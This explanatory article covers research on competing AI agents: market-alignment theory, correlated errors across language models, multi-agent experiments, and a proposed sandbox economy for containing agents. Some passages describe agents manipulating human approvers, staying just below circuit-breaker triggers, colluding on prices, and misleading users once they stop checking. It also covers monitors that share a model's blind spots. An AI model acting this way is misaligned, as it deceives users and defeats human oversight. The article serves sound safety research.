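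The agents also have to compete by responding to one another. In another example from the paper, a judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. Suppose each plans as though the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which leaves the judge just doubtful enough to acquit. The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, so consulting both biased sources works no better than convicting everyone.

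### Do real agents' biases balance?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a well-aligned combination of agents tends to exist. In one test, a language model stood in for the human and rated 1,000 moral scenarios, following a prompt to act as an everyday person with common sense. The same model also played 100 agents, each with a reworded version of that prompt. The best weighted combination of the agents had a squared error 52% lower than the best single agent. In a similar test on film ratings, with real viewers' averages as the target, the error was 75% lower. On opinion polls, combinations of up to nine language models matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

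A separate test computed the equilibria of small markets with up to six advisers. The user never did worse than the theory predicts, and going from one adviser to two usually helped a lot. These advisers were tables of payoffs, though, and didn't learn between rounds. The tests suggest that balanced combinations are common and that the mathematics is sound, but they don't show that language models competing for real customers would reach such an equilibrium.

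### One model for everyone, or one for each

Maya is one of 200 customers, and the others have different tastes. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that the result depends on whether providers can treat them separately.

Suppose there are dozens of coffees, and both Maya and another customer, Noor, would rather buy nothing than guess. The first adviser gets 1 if Maya finds the right coffee and 2 if Noor buys nothing. The second gets 1 if Noor finds the right coffee and 2 if Maya buys nothing. If each adviser must give everyone the same answers, whatever it tells Maya also reaches Noor. An adviser then gets 1 for speaking up instead of 2 for staying silent, so both stay silent and neither customer learns anything. If the advisers can answer each customer privately, the first gains by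 helping Maya and the second by helping Noor.

More generally, when providers personalise their models, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned agent if each provider's interests divide into a separate part for each user and the parts that concern any one user balance across providers. This guarantee still holds when a new user with unusual preferences arrives, whereas if every user gets the same model, one such newcomer can break it for everyone else. A stronger condition protects users of a shared model, but its errors in fitting polling data were about 40% larger.

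### How many independent agents would it take?

Opposed commercial interests are one way for biases to balance. Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's utility and each miss at random. If the misses are independent and average out to zero, the plain average of enough agents satisfies market alignment. With $|A|$ possible actions and $|Y|$ possible states of the facts, the probability of this is at least $1-\delta$ if the number of agents $k$ satisfies

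$$k > \frac{\ln(2|A||Y|) - \ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With two actions, two states, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 254 agents are enough. With ten actions and ten states, the number rises only to 415.

The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $k$ agents reduces the error only as much as averaging

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

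independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, 254 agents are worth 3.3 independent ones, and adding a million more would hardly change that. Collina and colleagues' own experiments point the same way. Had the flaws of their 100 agents been independent and centred on the human's ratings, the plain average would have been very accurate. It did badly, and on films it was worse than the best single agent. Only carefully chosen weights worked.

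### Different models make the same mistakes

Agents from different companies might be more independent than a single model given reworded prompts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs, so better models may provide less variety.

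The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.3%.

Random ranking is a harsh standard, though, since firms should all turn down someone who can't do the job. Models can likewise agree on a wrong answer because it is more plausible than other wrong answers. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how we expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions we compare.

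Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for wrong answers that attract many models by comparing each pair's shared errors with how often other models made them. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They also measured how different the models' writing was, using a compression program, which saves more space on two texts together when they share more patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost none of the shared failure. A buyer who wants independent advisers could therefore choose badly by picking them only because their opinions differ.

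This evidence of shared errors doesn't measure bias directly, since two models can make the same mistake about chemistry and still favour different drug companies. Shared errors weaken the argument from random misses more than the argument from opposed interests, which would still hold as long as the drug companies remained rivals.

### When copies all fail together

Copies of the same model are even more alike. In an Anthropic game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures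 even though they could talk to each other.

Agents do no harm by repeating a story title, but if they all make the same risky bet, they can lose everything at once. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and some will run on other models. It still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that correlation makes a milder kind of misalignment more dangerous, in which an agent behaves badly only in certain circumstances instead of secretly pursuing a bad goal everywhere. If thousands of copies meet those circumstances together, they may all behave badly at once. Bad ideas can spread between agents, as on OpenAI's message board, or agents can pick up the same problem from a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, without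 communicating. Evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goal wouldn't rule out this kind of failure.

Anderson therefore recommends that monitors run on different models than the agents they watch, ideally ones from different families. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, but only modestly. When they used one model to grade others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes that it also made as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family, but it also appeared with models from other companies.

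### Does learning make agents more alike?

Agents that start out identical can become different through separate experience. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Tieman and Markou argue that comparisons should cover an agent's memory, tools and past interactions as well as its model, although their own tests used models without any of these.

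Specialised skills don't guarantee opposed biases, however, because agents that learn separately can drift in the same direction, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Imitating a majority, pooling notes or averaging weights would also make agents more alike. Customers' choices can reduce variety too, because if everyone in town chose the adviser with the best record, its rivals might close. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements.

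Maya's protection depends on the advisers' interests not converging. Even when both behave identically by telling her the truth, she is protected because if one started to mislead her, the other would gain by winning her back. She would lose this protection if both learned from the same sales records to favour Ana.

All of these guarantees also assume that each agent commits to a fixed way of responding before the user chooses, and learning breaks that assumption. Collina and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that today's models have fixed weights and retain little between sessions, but they accept that other theories may become more relevant as agents retain more. An adviser that keeps learning could be honest while Maya compares records, then start favouring Ana once Maya stops checking.

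### A market designed to contain agents

The competition in Collina and colleagues' theory needs no regulator. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead want people to design the market in which agents compete. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first arise from many narrower agents working together, which they call patchwork AGI. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could send a second to find news, a third to extract figures from company filings and a fourth to analyse them, though none of the four could produce the report alone.

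Their case is partly economic, since a specialist is often cheaper than the most capable model. It also depends on individual models having large gaps in their abilities, which is less true of the newest models. If they are right, there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives, and a developer who tests one agent at a time could miss it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping such agents in a *sandbox economy*, a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with a few monitored connections to the outside. The market rules are one of four layers of protection, along with safety standards for each agent, monitoring by people and software, and outside regulation. They acknowledge difficulties with many of the rules.

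| Rule | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled exits | People approve actions that affect the real world | Agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve them |
| Charges for harm | An agent pays for the costs it imposes on others | It is often hard to estimate those costs in advance |
| Safety certificates | Certified agents can charge more | Without a premium, careless agents undercut careful ones |
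| Deposits | An agent loses its deposit if an AI judge finds it negligent or malicious | Other agents may manipulate the judge |
| Circuit breakers | Trading slows or stops when activity looks dangerous | Agents may learn to stay just below the threshold, so the triggers must be secret |
| Registered identities | Every agent has a permanent identity linked to its legal owner | Whoever captures the central systems could switch off the protections |

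Reputation scores would support these rules, as would a tamper-proof log of decisions that lets an investigator trace harm back through a chain of agents. The most detailed rule sets fees for adding entries to a shared database. An agent would pay little to add something new but a high fee to add an entry 95% the same as existing ones, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

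The proposal describes the kinds of rules a market needs, but it gives few of the rates or thresholds required to run one, and it reports no experiments. Tomašev and colleagues say many of the measures still need development. The governance graph is much narrower, but researchers have tried it on trading agents.

The proposal also requires every agent to be aligned before it enters the market, so it doesn't replace individual alignment. It relies on variety too. Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust together if their failures are largely uncorrelated, which is less likely if the traders, the AI judges and the monitoring software all run on similar models.

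### What if the competitors collude?

Maya's advisers could collude by taking turns, recommending Ana's coffee one month and Ben's the next regardless of quality. Each would average 5, less than the 6 they get from honesty. No deal to mislead her can benefit both, because their average payoff always equals hers. When market alignment holds exactly, anything that leaves the user worse off than honest advice also harms at least one of the agents whose interests make up the balance.

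The theory offers Maya no protection on price, however, because both shops gain if she pays five dollars instead of four, so no combination of their interests matches hers. The pricing experiments found collusion in this kind of case. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for suspicious patterns in the record of trades and confiscating the deposits of agents that fix prices. The Cournot experiment suggests that such penalties can reduce collusion, but someone has to monitor the trades. The town's customers could therefore rely on competition for honest advice about coffee, but they would still need the council to keep its price down.

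### Who pays for harm to other people?

Market alignment concerns the people who use the agents. If Maya's adviser helps her by flooding a website that others need, competition rewards the adviser.

A charge can correct this if someone can measure the harm. Unlike a ban, it still lets an agent go ahead when its need is urgent enough to justify paying. The roaster, for example, could set its penalty for flooding to match the other shop's loss, but it would have to know what flooding costs Ben. Harm that is rare, delayed or spread over many people is much harder to price, and people who have no agent in the market may have nobody to report it. Tomašev and colleagues want charges to reflect the full cost to society, but don't explain how a market operator would measure it.

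### Can users tell which agent is better?

Collina and colleagues assume that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears and knows how well each agent would serve her, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Maya would need about 200 purchases with each adviser, by the usual statistical standards, to tell one that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%. At one bag a week, that is nearly four years per adviser, and an adviser that keeps learning would have changed by then.

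She could ask her own agent to judge, but agents vary in how well they judge. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

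Variety also helps only if the other agents listen to the one that differs from the rest. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

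If the town's 200 customers pooled their records, roughly as a reputation system does, they could collect records of 200 purchases with each adviser in two weeks. Pooling works best when an adviser treats everyone alike. But the guarantee for customers with different tastes depends on advisers treating each customer separately, and an adviser that does so can be honest with Noor and still mislead Maya.
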